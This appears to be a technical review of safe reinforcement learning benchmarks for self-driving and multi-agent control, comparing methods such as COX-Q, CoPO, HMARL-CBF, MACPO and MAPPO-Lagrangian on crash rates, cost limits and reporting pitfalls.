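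A training curve can make a driver look safer than it is. The Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty using only the costs it observes in the training scenes. If the driver has memorised where a particular road bends, its cost there can fall below the limit. The method then lowers the penalty, even though the driver would still crash on other roads.

A new scene can change the traffic and the positions of the obstacles as well as the road layout, so the effect may not come from road layout alone. Another experiment by the same group had no scattered obstacles and reported crashes into other vehicles separately from leaving the road. Both rates fell sharply as the number of training scenes increased. So at least some collisions with traffic came from too little variety in training, a problem that can also affect a single robot. The experiment doesn't show whether the variety that helped was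 in the roads or in the traffic.

Training on more generated maps didn't always help. It brought no improvement when Li and colleagues tested PPO drivers on 100 real scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. When they trained SAC drivers on 100 scenes in varying mixtures of real and generated, success on the real test scenes rose with the share of real training scenes.

They attribute this to the general difference between simulated and real data. But the traffic changed along with the roads, from scripted cars that brake for the learner to replayed cars that don't. A driver would fail this test if it had learned to push in front of IDM cars, or if it could not handle real road shapes. Putting IDM traffic on the real maps, which MetaDrive allows, would help separate the two explanations.

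### SafeDreamer, on one familiar road

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reported much better driving on MetaDrive. Its method first learns a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next and what reward and cost will follow. The version used for driving then trains its policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps, with a Lagrangian penalty on the predicted cost. The policy can therefore train on many predicted collisions for every real one.

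Their cost rule differed from the 2021 rule. Each step cost 1 if the car collided or was off the road, so leaving the road counted in full. After 4 million training steps, the driver reached its destination in all ten test episodes, with an average cost of 2.2. PPO with reward shaping reached the destination 72% of the time, with a cost of 14.1.

The improvement over PPO is large, but 2.2 is still above the original limit of 1, and further above the limit of 0.01 that *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) gives for this test. Every trip succeeded, but the car spent an average of about two steps per trip in contact with something or off the road.

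The test was also easier because Huang and colleagues trained and tested on the same road and varied only the vehicles' starting positions. Given the earlier finding about unfamiliar scenes, this result isn't evidence of safe driving in general. Ten episodes is a small sample too, since a driver that failed a quarter of its trips would still complete ten in a row about 6% of the time.

Raw numbers can hardly be compared across studies, so only the differences between methods within each study are informative. For example, PPO with reward shaping had a cost of 3.33 and a success rate of 0.21 in 2021, but a cost of 14.1 and a success rate of 0.72 here. The cost rule, the road and the setup had all changed, and a car that gets further has more opportunities to collide.

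The driver's behavior in traffic is probably more interesting than its score. Huang and colleagues observed that it stopped when the road ahead was crowded, waited, and moved on when the traffic thinned. It could not have learned this sensible response from an obstacle course of cones, because cones don't move. The response also relies on other traffic continuing to move while the learner waits.

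### Junctions and overtaking in SMARTS

The most detailed breakdown of failures comes from SMARTS, where Li, Kooij and Spaan tested the COX-Q method in three scenes: overtaking a slow car on a two-lane highway, turning left across a junction without traffic lights, and doing the same at a T-junction. The surrounding cars follow scripted driving models with varied settings and respond to the learner. The learner has 60 seconds to reach its goal. Its reward is the distance it travels in metres, plus 30 if it reaches the goal.

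The learner incurred a cost of 10 whenever it collided, left the road or drove on the wrong side, and the episode ended. Straying from the planned route also incurred a cost of 10 but didn't end the episode. The cost limit was 0.01, which allows one unsafe event in 1,000 episodes. Li, Kooij and Spaan chose a limit this strict so that reward and cost would often conflict.

COX-Q is designed for that situation. Many off-policy methods, those that learn from stored experience, explore by nudging each action towards whatever an optimistic estimate says will earn more. With a cost involved, such a nudge can push the car further into danger, or the penalty can grow so strong that the car gives up on its goal. Write g_r for the direction of change in the action that raises estimated reward fastest, and g_c for the direction that raises estimated cost fastest. When the estimated cost is over the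 limit, COX-Q looks for a nudge g that satisfies

⟨g_r, g⟩ ≥ 0 and ⟨g_c, g⟩ ≤ 0

where the brackets measure how far two directions agree. In words, the nudge may not lower the expected reward or raise the expected cost. Of all the nudges that qualify, the method takes the one closest to the direction it would otherwise have chosen.

After 512,000 training steps, each driver ran 2,000 test episodes. The table shows how many ended in each kind of failure for three of the five methods. ORAC is an earlier method that also explores optimistically but has no such rule for conflicts. Li, Kooij and Spaan rebuilt it with the same value estimates as COX-Q so that the two would differ only in how they explore.

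| Scene | Method | Collision | Off the road | Wrong side | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | PPO with PID Lagrangian | 331 | 96 | 3 | 0 |
| Overtaking | ORAC | 97 | 3 | 0 | 887 |
| Overtaking | COX-Q | 99 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Junction | PPO with PID Lagrangian | 183 | 22 | 9 | 0 |
| Junction | ORAC | 18 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Junction | COX-Q | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| T-junction | PPO with PID Lagrangian | 195 | 91 | 3 | 0 |
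| T-junction | ORAC | 28 | 5 | 0 | 86 |
| T-junction | COX-Q | 21 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result, from COX-Q at the junction, still exceeded the limit of 1 unsafe ending per 1,000 episodes. COX-Q had 14 in 2,000, or 7 per 1,000. In overtaking, it had about 51 per 1,000.

In the overtaking scene, ORAC had 100 unsafe endings and COX-Q had 103, so their costs from these endings were nearly the same. But ORAC ran out of time in 44% of its episodes, and COX-Q never did. Excluding those episodes, ORAC collided in 97 of 1,113, or 8.7%, compared with 5.0% for COX-Q. Comparing only the costs would make the two drivers seem equally safe, even though ORAC stayed behind the slow car much of the time.

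The methods rank differently by number of unsafe events during training. CAL, another off-policy method, had fewer than COX-Q in all three scenes. At the junction, for example, CAL had 739 and COX-Q had 1,123, but CAL's final policy collided about twice as often there (23 times, compared with 12 for COX-Q).

These figures come from a single training run per method. Two thousand test episodes measure one trained driver quite precisely, but they don't show how much a second run would differ, and the MetaDrive results varied considerably between seeds. Even for these particular drivers, the difference between 12 and 18 collisions at the junction could be chance. The difference between 0 and 887 timeouts is too large to be chance, though another seed might still have produced a bolder ORAC driver with fewer timeouts.

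Li, Kooij and Spaan also ran both exploration rules on Safety-Gymnasium's single-robot navigation tasks, where the two performed about equally well. Reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of COX-Q's early training steps there, because the obstacles are sparse. The driving scenes therefore exposed a weakness that the navigation tasks did not, but it isn't clear that the other drivers were the reason. The cost limit was 10 in the navigation tasks and 0.01 in the driving scenes, and a stricter limit would create more conflict between reward and cost even without traffic.

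### Telling traffic from obstacles, road layout and speed

In SMARTS, the COX-Q driver failed less often than the PPO driver, and a larger share of its failures were collisions. Over the three scenes, COX-Q left the road 6 times and PPO 209 times, a 97% reduction. COX-Q also had 81% fewer collisions, 132 compared with 709, but these made up 96% of its 138 unsafe endings. Li, Kooij and Spaan describe no scattered obstacles in these scenes, so nearly all the collisions were presumably with other vehicles. Staying on the road therefore seems easier to learn than avoiding other vehicles.

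A collision with traffic isn't necessarily an interaction hazard, though. In the overtaking scene, Li, Kooij and Spaan attribute many collisions to the simulator, which moves scripted cars between lanes instantly, with no turn signal or drift towards the line. A driver alongside could not react in time. Unless the scripted car changed lanes because of something the learner did, the hazard is closer to a falling rock than to a misjudged merge. At the junctions, the other cars do respond to the learner, but the counts don't record who failed to give way.

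MetaDrive sums its costs, so readers can't tell how much of the published 1.90 for the Lagrangian version of SAC came from obstacles and how much from moving cars. SafeDreamer's total of 2.2 also includes time off the road.

In the 2021 experiments, collisions didn't end an episode, so the 29% of trips that this SAC driver failed to complete must have ended off the road or run out of time. Some of these failures may have begun with a collision that knocked the car off course or left it stuck. The cost therefore mainly reflects collisions, while the success rate mainly reflects leaving the road or making too little progress.

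Even separate collision counts for each type of object would not identify every cause. If a driver swerves round a cone into the next lane and hits a moving car, the crash counts as a collision with traffic, although the driver might not have hit the car if the cone had not been there.

Conversely, another car can cause what counts as a road-keeping failure. When Li, Kooij and Spaan tried giving collisions a higher cost than leaving the road, the learner began driving off the road when a collision threatened, because that had the lower cost. They went back to a cost of 10 for both.

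The effect of speed is the least certain of all. MetaDrive's reward includes a small bonus for driving fast, but none of these studies reports costs by the car's speed. The car's brakes matter as much. By default, a learner in SMARTS can stop from top speed in a tenth of a second, which would let it escape almost any conflict with another vehicle. Li, Kooij and Spaan limited acceleration and braking to 6.5 metres per second squared and let the driver change its action only four times a second. At 20 metres per second, the car needs about 31 metres to stop under this limit, so it has to anticipate what other drivers will do.

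## Experiments with many learning drivers on one road

The scripted cars in MetaDrive and SMARTS respond to a learner, but training never changes their rules. In MetaDrive's multi-agent scenes, every car has a learning driver, so each driver can adapt to how the others drive. Peng, Li and colleagues developed five of these scenes in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (2021) to study how drivers with separate destinations could learn to share a road. MetaDrive's benchmark includes those five and a sixth on generated maps.

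| Scene | Cars at the start | What drivers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 40 | Merge into a two-lane circle and leave it at one of four exits |
| Intersection | 30 | Turn, or make a U-turn, across oncoming traffic with no protected phase |
| Tollgate | 40 | Queue for a booth, then stop inside it for 3 seconds |
| Bottleneck | 20 | Take turns through a narrow stretch |
| Car park | 10 | Manoeuvre around eight parking slots, sometimes reversing to make room |
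| Generated maps | Not given | Drive through three randomly joined road pieces |

Cars start at random points, and a trip ends when the car arrives, crashes or leaves the road. A new car appears immediately, but the old one stays in place for ten steps, or two seconds, and any car that hits it also fails. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 20 metres in that time, so one mistake can lead to several failures. At the tollgate, a driver also fails by leaving the booth too early.

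### Why each driver's problem keeps changing

From the point of view of one driver, the other drivers are part of the environment. Write a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except driver i, and π₋ᵢ for their policies. The chance that driver i's action leads from state s to state s′ is then

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

where the sum runs over everything the others might do. P describes the physics of the simulator and stays fixed. Pᵢ changes whenever the other drivers update their policies.

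Suppose a driver at the bottleneck gains 3 by cutting in successfully and loses 5 in a crash. If the car behind brakes 95% of the time, cutting in is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 5 = 2.6 on average. If later training makes that car brake only 60% of the time, cutting in is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2, so what the driver learned about it is out of date.

In Peng and colleagues' experiments, all the cars share one set of neural networks, so every update changes all the drivers at once. Sharing makes learning much faster because the networks learn from every car's experience. A million simulator steps cover about 55 hours of traffic, which, with around 40 cars on the road, provides more than 2,000 hours of individual driving. The drawback is that drivers encounter only copies of themselves during training.

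### Independent PPO and critics that see the neighbours

Independent PPO is the simplest approach. Each driver learns as if it were alone, and treats the other cars as moving parts of the road. All the cars first drive with the current policy for 1,024 steps and store what they observed, did and earned. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward a car can still expect from each situation. The method then compares what happened with what the critic expected:

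A = r + γ V(next situation) − V(current situation)

Here r is the reward for the step, V is the critic's estimate, and γ is a discount of 0.99. If the critic's estimate was 40 before the action and 42 after it, and the car received a reward of 1, then A is 1 + 0.99 × 42 − 40 = 2.58. The action turned out better than estimated, so the update makes it more likely. PPO limits how much each update can gain by changing an action's probability, then collects new data and repeats.

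Each step lasts 0.2 seconds and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a reward 20 seconds away counts for only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its full value. This gives drivers some reason to push forward even where queuing would get everyone through sooner.

One way to help is to give the critic more information. Drivers use the critic only during training, so it can receive readings that a car would not have on the road. Li and colleagues tested two versions. The first concatenates the states of the four nearest cars, joining them end to end into one long input. The second averages the states of all cars within 10 metres.

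A drawback of concatenation is that the part of the input that described one car can describe a different car a moment later, because the four nearest cars keep changing. Averaging gives a shorter and steadier input but loses detail. For example, a fast car and a stationary one average to a moderate speed that neither car has.

### CoPO, or how much to care about the car next to you

Peng and colleagues' own method, Coordinated Policy Optimization (CoPO), changes what each driver tries to achieve. It mixes the driver's own reward with the average reward of the cars within 10 metres:

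r_C = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × neighbourhood reward

The angle φ sets how much weight the driver gives to its own reward and to its neighbourhood's. At 0° it maximises only its own reward, and at 90° only the neighbourhood's. At −90° it would try to lower its neighbours' reward.

Suppose a driver at the bottleneck can either push in, which gives it a reward of 2 and a neighbourhood reward of −1, or wait, which gives it 0 and a neighbourhood reward of 1. At 0°, pushing in is worth 2 and waiting is worth 0. At 60°, pushing in is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.87 × 1 = 0.13 and waiting is worth 0.87. The two are equal at 45°, so a driver with a larger angle will wait.

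Choosing φ by hand for every scene would take a lot of work, so CoPO learns it too. Each new car draws its own angle from a bell-shaped distribution. After updating the policies on the mixed reward, CoPO estimates how a small shift in the mean or spread of that distribution would have changed the average reward of all the cars on the road, and it moves both in the direction that raises this average. During training, the spread shrank and the mean rose gradually from zero, which made drivers more considerate because this improved the average reward.

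When Peng and colleagues trained every driver directly on the average reward of all the cars, the success rate was 0% in all five scenes. They explain that a driver can't work out how its own actions affect an average over so many cars, which is also the problem with a shared collision cost. Training on the neighbourhood reward alone worked better, with a success rate of 67% at the intersection but only 6% in the car park.

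CoPO's improvement may not come entirely from considerate driving. When the angles were drawn from a fixed, narrow distribution around zero, which made drivers nearly selfish, the success rate at the intersection was still 70%, compared with 60% for independent PPO and 79% for full CoPO. At the tollgate, the same change reduced the success rate to 60%, below independent PPO's 83%.

### The published success rates

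Li and colleagues later trained these methods for the MetaDrive benchmark, using a million steps per run and eight random seeds. Their results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destinations. "Growing traffic" is a form of independent PPO that starts with a quarter of the cars and adds the rest in stages.

| Method | Bottleneck | Tollgate | Intersection | Roundabout | Car park | Generated maps |
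|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 74 | 75 | 74 | 65 | 21 | 84 |
| Critic, averaged neighbours | 65 | 49 | 72 | 69 | 14 | 80 |
| Critic, concatenated neighbours | 52 | 32 | 63 | 65 | 5 | 75 |
| Growing traffic | 66 | 53 | 68 | 82 | 16 | 78 |
| CoPO | 73 | 80 | 78 | 74 | 21 | 80 |

Concatenating the neighbours' states did worse than averaging them in every scene, and averaging beat independent PPO only at the roundabout. Li and colleagues suggest that concatenation makes learning harder because the input is much larger and the neighbours it describes keep changing.

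CoPO's advantage over independent PPO is smaller than its reputation might suggest. The differences of 1 and 5 percentage points at the bottleneck and the tollgate mean little, because success rates there varied by about 15 points between seeds. CoPO's 9-point lead at the roundabout is more convincing, although the growing-traffic method did even better there.

The original CoPO results were different, which Li and colleagues attribute to updates to MetaDrive. Their figures come from version 0.2.5. More recently, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, retrained both methods as baselines for a new one. The next table compares the three sets of results in percentages.

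| Scene | Independent PPO, original | Version 0.2.5 | 2025 rerun | CoPO, original | Version 0.2.5 | 2025 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 60 | 74 | 72 | 79 | 78 | 73 |
| Roundabout | 71 | 65 | 85 | 74 | 74 | 80 |
| Bottleneck | 72 | 74 | 9 | 80 | 73 | 75 |
| Tollgate | 83 | 75 | 8 | 86 | 80 | 0 |
| Car park | 61 | 21 | – | 65 | 21 | – |

In the car park, both methods lost more than 40 points between the first two sets of runs. The drops were similar in size, so they probably came from the simulator rather than from how considerate the drivers were.

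Different numbers of cars explain some of the 2025 differences. Ahmad and colleagues used 30 cars at the roundabout instead of 40, which should make it easier, and 25 at the bottleneck instead of 20. But the tollgate had 40 cars as before, and CoPO's success rate there still fell from 80% to zero. With changes this large, comparing a new method's score with a baseline from an old paper is not very informative. Researchers have to run both methods in the same version of the simulator, and even then a baseline that scores 0% may be badly tuned.

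### What went wrong at the intersection

Peng and colleagues also plotted the paths of all the cars at the intersection during one episode, which shows how drivers failed. Drivers trained by the other methods tended to rush into the middle, where some crashed and the rest blocked one another until nobody could get through. CoPO drivers more often gave way and crossed in groups, and they had far fewer crashes.

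Drivers trained with CoPO learned to queue, yield and reverse out of another car's way in various scenes, but they also learned to overtake slow cars and cut in. Peng and colleagues illustrate cutting in with three cases where the manoeuvre was much the same but the outcome depended on how the second driver responded. The cars collided when the second car kept to its path, but not when it yielded or changed lanes.

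This fits the working definition of an interaction hazard almost exactly, and a robot alone among obstacles could not encounter it. But three selected cases don't show how common such crashes are. The published crash totals also include cars that left the road, and they appear only in charts scaled between the best and worst episodes.

Two further tests suggest that drivers came to rely on the traffic they had trained in. At the roundabout and the intersection, independent PPO drivers did worse when the test began with fewer cars than in training, although having fewer obstacles normally makes driving easier. Peng and colleagues conclude that these drivers had overfitted to the number of cars. CoPO drivers didn't have this problem in those two scenes, but every method overfitted somewhat in the car park.

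In the second test, rule-based drivers replaced some of the learned ones. With a quarter of the cars replaced, the success rate of independent PPO at the tollgate fell from 83% to 44%, while CoPO's stayed at 86%. At the roundabout, independent PPO fell from 71% to 55% and CoPO from 74% to 72%. CoPO drivers meet a range of more and less selfish partners during training, which Peng and colleagues believe makes them more adaptable. But when three quarters of the cars in the car park were rule-based, CoPO's success rate dropped from 65% to 39%.

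### Barrier functions in traffic

Ahmad and colleagues take a different approach to safety. Their method, HMARL-CBF, uses control barrier functions, which restrict what a car may do at every moment. A barrier function b measures the remaining safety margin. For two cars it can be the distance between them minus the distance they need to keep, so b is positive while they are safe and zero at the edge of danger. In its simplest form, the rule is

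rate of change of b ≥ −k b

where k is a positive constant. With k = 0.5 per second, a car with a margin of 20 metres may reduce it by up to 10 metres per second. With 4 metres left, it may close at only 2 metres per second, and with no margin left it may not get any closer. As long as every action obeys the rule, the margin never becomes negative.

At each step, the car solves a small optimisation problem to find a gentle action that brings it close to its target speed and heading. The action must satisfy the barrier rule for every nearby car, the road edges and any tollbooth. The required distance between cars grows with speed. Training adjusts settings such as the size of the safety zones and how fast a car may use up its margin.

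A second learned policy handles cooperation by choosing among five skills: cruising, speeding up, slowing down to yield, and changing lanes to the left or right. The barrier rules apply whichever skill it picks. A barrier is meant to prevent every unsafe step, unlike a limit on average cost.

Over five seeds, the main version of HMARL-CBF reached success rates of 97% at the intersection and 99% at the roundabout, bottleneck, tollgate and a new motorway merge. It trained for 300,000 steps, compared with a million for the baselines. Ahmad and colleagues also credit the baselines with more than 2,000 hours of individual driving, as if these were additional to the million steps, but according to Peng and colleagues, those hours are the same steps counted separately for each car.

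The results are impressive, but the method uses information that the other drivers lack. It is given equations for how a car moves, and its barrier rule uses the positions and speeds of nearby cars, whereas standard MetaDrive drivers have to infer speed from successive distance readings. The proof of safety also assumes that a car starts in a safe state and can always find an action that satisfies every rule, but a car boxed in on both sides might have no such action. The equations also only approximate the simulator's physics, so a failure rate of 1 to 3% isn't surprising.

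The comparison also leaves out the car park. Ahmad and colleagues replaced it with the merge because safety is less challenging at the car park's low speeds. Yet the car park was by far the hardest scene for learning drivers in the MetaDrive benchmark. Drivers may find it difficult to get out of each other's way in a tight space, even when they are moving too slowly to do much damage.

When Ahmad and colleagues replaced the learned choice of skills with a random one but kept the barriers, success fell to 68% at the roundabout and 65% at the bottleneck. Avoiding nearby cars is evidently not enough where drivers have to take turns. When they instead switched off the road-edge rule at random half the time, success fell further, to 60% and 55%. Much of the barriers' benefit in these scenes therefore comes from keeping cars on the road rather than from avoiding other drivers.

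### When crashes make traffic look faster

Crashes can shorten average travel time, so a short average doesn't necessarily mean that drivers cooperate well. Ahmad and colleagues noticed this at the tollgate, where several baselines had very low success rates but shorter average trips than their own method. Most of the baselines' cars crashed early, so the remaining cars finished sooner.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of ten cars each approach a bottleneck that lets one car through every 4 seconds. In the careful group, all ten queue and arrive between 14 and 50 seconds, for an average of 32 seconds. In the reckless group, six cars crash after 8 seconds and disappear, and the other four arrive after 14, 18, 22 and 26 seconds.

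| Measure | Careful group | Reckless group |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 40% |
| Average time of cars that arrived | 32 s | 20 s |
| Average time of all cars | 32 s | 12.8 s |
| Average time of all cars, divided by success rate | 32 s | 32 s |

The reckless group looks much faster whether trip time is averaged over the survivors or over all cars. The survivors did get through sooner, because the six crashed cars had left the queue. The average over all cars is lower still because it includes the six very short trips that ended in crashes. MetaDrive replaces each crashed car with a new one, so the road doesn't empty as it does here, and the short trips probably matter more.

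Ahmad and colleagues correct for this by dividing the average time by the success rate, as in the last row. This helps, but the two groups in this example still tie, even though more than half of the reckless drivers crashed. If the crashes had happened after 6 seconds instead of 8, the reckless group would have had the better score, at 29 seconds.

The effect is large in the reported results. At the tollgate, independent PPO has a corrected time of 2,809 steps and a success rate of 8%, so its uncorrected average must have been about 225 steps. The barrier method averaged about 366 steps with 99% success. At the roundabout, growing traffic has a shorter corrected time than the main barrier method (333 steps against 403), although 18% of its cars failed to arrive, compared with 1% of the barrier method's. Travel times are easier to interpret when they cover only completed trips and are reported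 with the success rate, but even then a crash can clear the road for the other cars.

### Blocked cars and crashed cars

In a deadlock, by contrast, nobody crashes and nobody arrives. Larger crash penalties might discourage reckless driving, but they could make deadlocks worse.

Peng and colleagues use a measure of efficiency that can help tell the two apart. It subtracts the number of failed cars from the number of successful ones and divides by the length of the episode. Suppose 70 out of 100 cars arrive. If the other 30 crash, the numerator is 70 − 30 = 40. If the other 30 are still stuck at the end, they count as neither successes nor failures, and the numerator is 70. The success rate is 70% in both cases. In the bottleneck example, the numerator is 10 for the careful group and −2 for the reckless group, so the short trips don't make the reckless group look more efficient.

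Counts of each outcome, like those for the single drivers in SMARTS, would be clearer than any combined score. Cars still driving normally when the episode ended would need a separate count, since they hadn't failed.

Ahmad and colleagues describe one case where such counts would have been useful. When they narrowed the lanes at the intersection from 3.5 to 3.25 metres, success fell from 97% to 90%. Some cars got stuck while trying to change lanes and timed out, and others hit the edge of the road. Both outcomes lower the success rate, although only the second involves an impact.

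### Penalties in place of cost limits

None of these studies reports results for drivers with their own cost limits. The benchmark methods rely on a fixed penalty for crashing. Ahmad and colleagues tested the effect of changing that penalty by multiplying the safety penalties at the bottleneck by 5 and by 10.

| Method | Original penalties | 5 times larger | 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 9% | 58% | 18% |
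| Growing traffic | 34% | 40% | 55% |
| Critic, averaged neighbours | 48% | 62% | 42% |
| CoPO | 75% | 72% | 66% |

Raising the penalty improved one method's success rate throughout, improved two others' only up to a point, and slightly lowered CoPO's. Choosing a penalty by hand is already hard with one driver, and with many learning drivers the right value also depends on how the others learn to drive.

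A Lagrangian method would adjust the penalty automatically to meet a given limit. Ahmad and colleagues compared their method with a multi-agent Lagrangian method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, but on simple navigation tasks with lidar rather than on MetaDrive's roads. They object that the number of constraints grows with the number of agents. That may be less of a problem in these scenes, because if all the drivers share one network and start at random places, they have the same expected cost, and a single limit on the average cost per car could cover them all.

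The closest attempt comes from Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Many penalty methods do nothing until a policy exceeds its cost limit. Theirs also gives a small incentive for staying below it. If x is the estimated cost minus the limit, the penalty is

x when x ≥ 0, and α(e^(x/α) − 1) when x < 0

With α = 0.5, a policy 0.5 below the limit has a penalty of about −0.32, which works as a bonus. At 5 below the limit, the bonus has levelled off at 0.5, so the policy gains almost nothing by becoming more cautious.

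Hazra and colleagues tested a multi-agent version, MAIP3O, with ten cars at MetaDrive's intersection and in its car park. The drivers trained on the sum of all their rewards and had a form of memory to make up for their limited view. The safety signal was the removal of cars that crashed or left the road. Hazra and colleagues describe MAIP3O's collective reward as comparable to that of two other multi-agent methods, and treat reward as the main objective in these scenes. They don't discuss crash rates or the cost to each car, so the experiment gives little evidence of whether the incentive made the cars safer.

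Their evaluation episodes ended as soon as any car crashed, which made the test strict. If each of ten drivers independently had a 10% chance of crashing in an episode, all ten would get through only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of episodes. So a group of drivers who each seem fairly safe can do badly on this test, and the drop in their collective reward would not be enough to identify which driver was at fault.

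## Experiments with several learning controllers in Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium's multi-agent experiments set a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode, whereas the drivers in MetaDrive's multi-agent scenes learned without explicit cost limits. Most of Safety-Gymnasium's published multi-agent results come from tasks in which several controllers move a single body, and only a few involve robots that could collide.

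Most of the constrained results come from two algorithms introduced in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021). MACPO extends the trust-region method CPO to several agents, and MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a learned cost penalty to MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO.

### MACPO: one agent at a time

In MACPO, the agents update their policies in turn. Each looks for the change that would raise the team's reward most, given the new policies of the agents that have already updated. The change has to keep the agent's own estimated cost within its limit, and it can't alter the agent's behavior too much at once. In the notation of *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agent i solves

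maximise over Δ: gᵢ · Δ

subject to: cᵢ + bᵢ · Δ ≤ 0 and ½ Δᵀ Hᵢ Δ ≤ δ

Here Δ is the change in the agent's policy parameters, gᵢ and bᵢ are the rates at which reward and cost change with Δ, and cᵢ is the current cost minus the limit. The last condition defines the trust region. Hᵢ converts a change in parameters into a change in behavior, and δ is the largest change in behavior allowed.

If an agent's cost is 20 and its limit is 25, then cᵢ is −5, so the update may raise the estimated cost by up to 5. If its cost is 40, the update has to lower the estimate by 15. When no change inside the trust region can do that, MACPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost, as *SafeDiSTL* (2026) explains.

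### How one agent's update changes another's cost

Two controllers can break a safety limit together even when each one's update would be safe alone. Suppose they share a four-legged robot with a speed threshold of 3 metres per second, one moving the front legs and the other the back. Each contributes 1.4, so the robot moves at 2.8. If either controller raises its contribution to 1.6, the robot reaches 3.0 and stays within the threshold. If both do, it moves at 3.2 and incurs a cost at every step.

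The effect can also be delayed. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light. It may not endanger other cars at that moment, but it can disrupt traffic in a way that leads to accidents soon afterwards.

MACPO's theory deals with this through an upper bound on each agent's new cost. With one kind of cost per agent, the bound is

new Jᵢ ≤ old Jᵢ + Lᵢ + νᵢ (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ)

νᵢ = 4γ max|Aᵢ| / (1 − γ)²

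Lᵢ estimates how agent i's new policy changes its own cost, ignoring the other agents' new policies. Each D is the largest change in one agent's behavior in any state, measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. γ is the discount factor, and max|Aᵢ| is the most that a single action can raise or lower agent i's expected cost. The other agents' updates affect the bound only through the D terms, so if every agent changes very little, each can check its own estimated cost and ignore the others' updates.

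From this, Gu and colleagues prove that the team's reward never falls and that every agent stays within its limits throughout training. The proof covers every policy, including the first, so the agents have to start from a safe one. It also requires exact cost estimates and the largest change in behavior over all possible states, which is usually impossible to compute. The practical version limits the average change instead and estimates costs from a finite sample of experience.

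The steps in real training are also far too large for the bound to be useful. Ji and colleagues trained MACPO with a discount of 0.99 and a target change of 0.01 per update. Take two agents that each change by 0.01 in every state, and suppose that max|Aᵢ| is 1. The last term of the bound is then

39,600 × 1 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 792

With a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so a bound that allows an increase of 792 rules nothing out. To bring the term down to 1, each agent would have to change about 800 times less per update, which would make training far too slow. MACPO borrows the structure of the proof, but only experiments can show whether it keeps to a limit in practice. *SafeDiSTL* likewise warns that its practical updates don't guarantee safety on every run.

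### MAPPO-Lagrangian: a penalty on cost

MAPPO trains each agent's policy with PPO, using a critic that draws on information from all the agents during training. MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a second critic for cost and combines the two estimates:

A = A_reward − λ A_cost

If an action would bring 2 more reward and 0.5 more cost than expected, its combined value is 1.5 when λ = 1, so training makes the action more likely, but −1 when λ = 6, so training makes it less likely. Training also adjusts λ, as in the single-agent method.

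MAPPO-Lagrangian is simpler than MACPO because no agent has to solve a constrained problem at every update. But its results depend on how fast λ, the Lagrange multiplier, changes, and Ji and colleagues warn that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to such settings. Differences between MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO therefore partly reflect how well each was tuned. Ji and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.78 for λ with several agents and 0.035 with one, though these rates aren't directly comparable because the two versions used different optimisers.

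### Eight tasks, of which the main table lists seven

Ji and colleagues tested both algorithms on the velocity tasks, where a robot earns reward for running and incurs a cost of 1 at each step above a speed threshold. They divided each reward by the reward unconstrained MAPPO earned on the same task, and each cost by the limit of 25. A normalized reward of 0.5 is half of MAPPO's, and a normalized cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

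The paper refers to eight multi-agent tasks, but its main table gives normalised results for only seven. The appendix gives raw scores for the eighth, a swimming robot with two controllers, and the last row below shows them normalised in the same way. In the task names, "2 × 4" means two controllers with four joints each.

| Task | MAPPO cost | MAPPO-Lagrangian reward | MAPPO-Lagrangian cost | MACPO reward | MACPO cost |
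|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 × 4 | 35.76 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Ant, 4 × 2 | 38.01 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 × 3 | 39.02 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.28 |
| HalfCheetah, 6 × 1 | 39.23 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Hopper, 3 × 1 | 22.58 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Humanoid, 9 and 8 joints | 6.34 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.30 |
| Walker2d, 2 × 3 | 22.99 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 1.21 |
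| Swimmer, 2 × 1 | 4.08 | 0.70 | 2.39 | −0.10 | 0.83 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian kept to the limit on all seven tasks in the main table, while earning 28% to 60% of MAPPO's reward. It exceeded the limit only on the swimmer task, which the table omits, with a raw cost of 59.73. Omitting this task makes MAPPO-Lagrangian look more reliable than it was. MACPO kept to the limit on the swimmer task but earned a negative reward, so it is unlikely to have learned to swim. MAPPO-Lagrangian's swimmer result and MACPO's four violations conflict with Ji and colleagues' remark that all the safe methods stayed within the limit on velocity tasks.

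Those violations were small, though. MACPO's raw costs on the four tasks were between 25.78 and 32.50. The lowest, on Hopper, exceeds the limit by less than one unsafe step, which could easily be chance because each figure comes from only ten evaluation runs. Unconstrained MAPPO, by comparison, spent more than 980 steps per episode above the threshold on the six-controller HalfCheetah.

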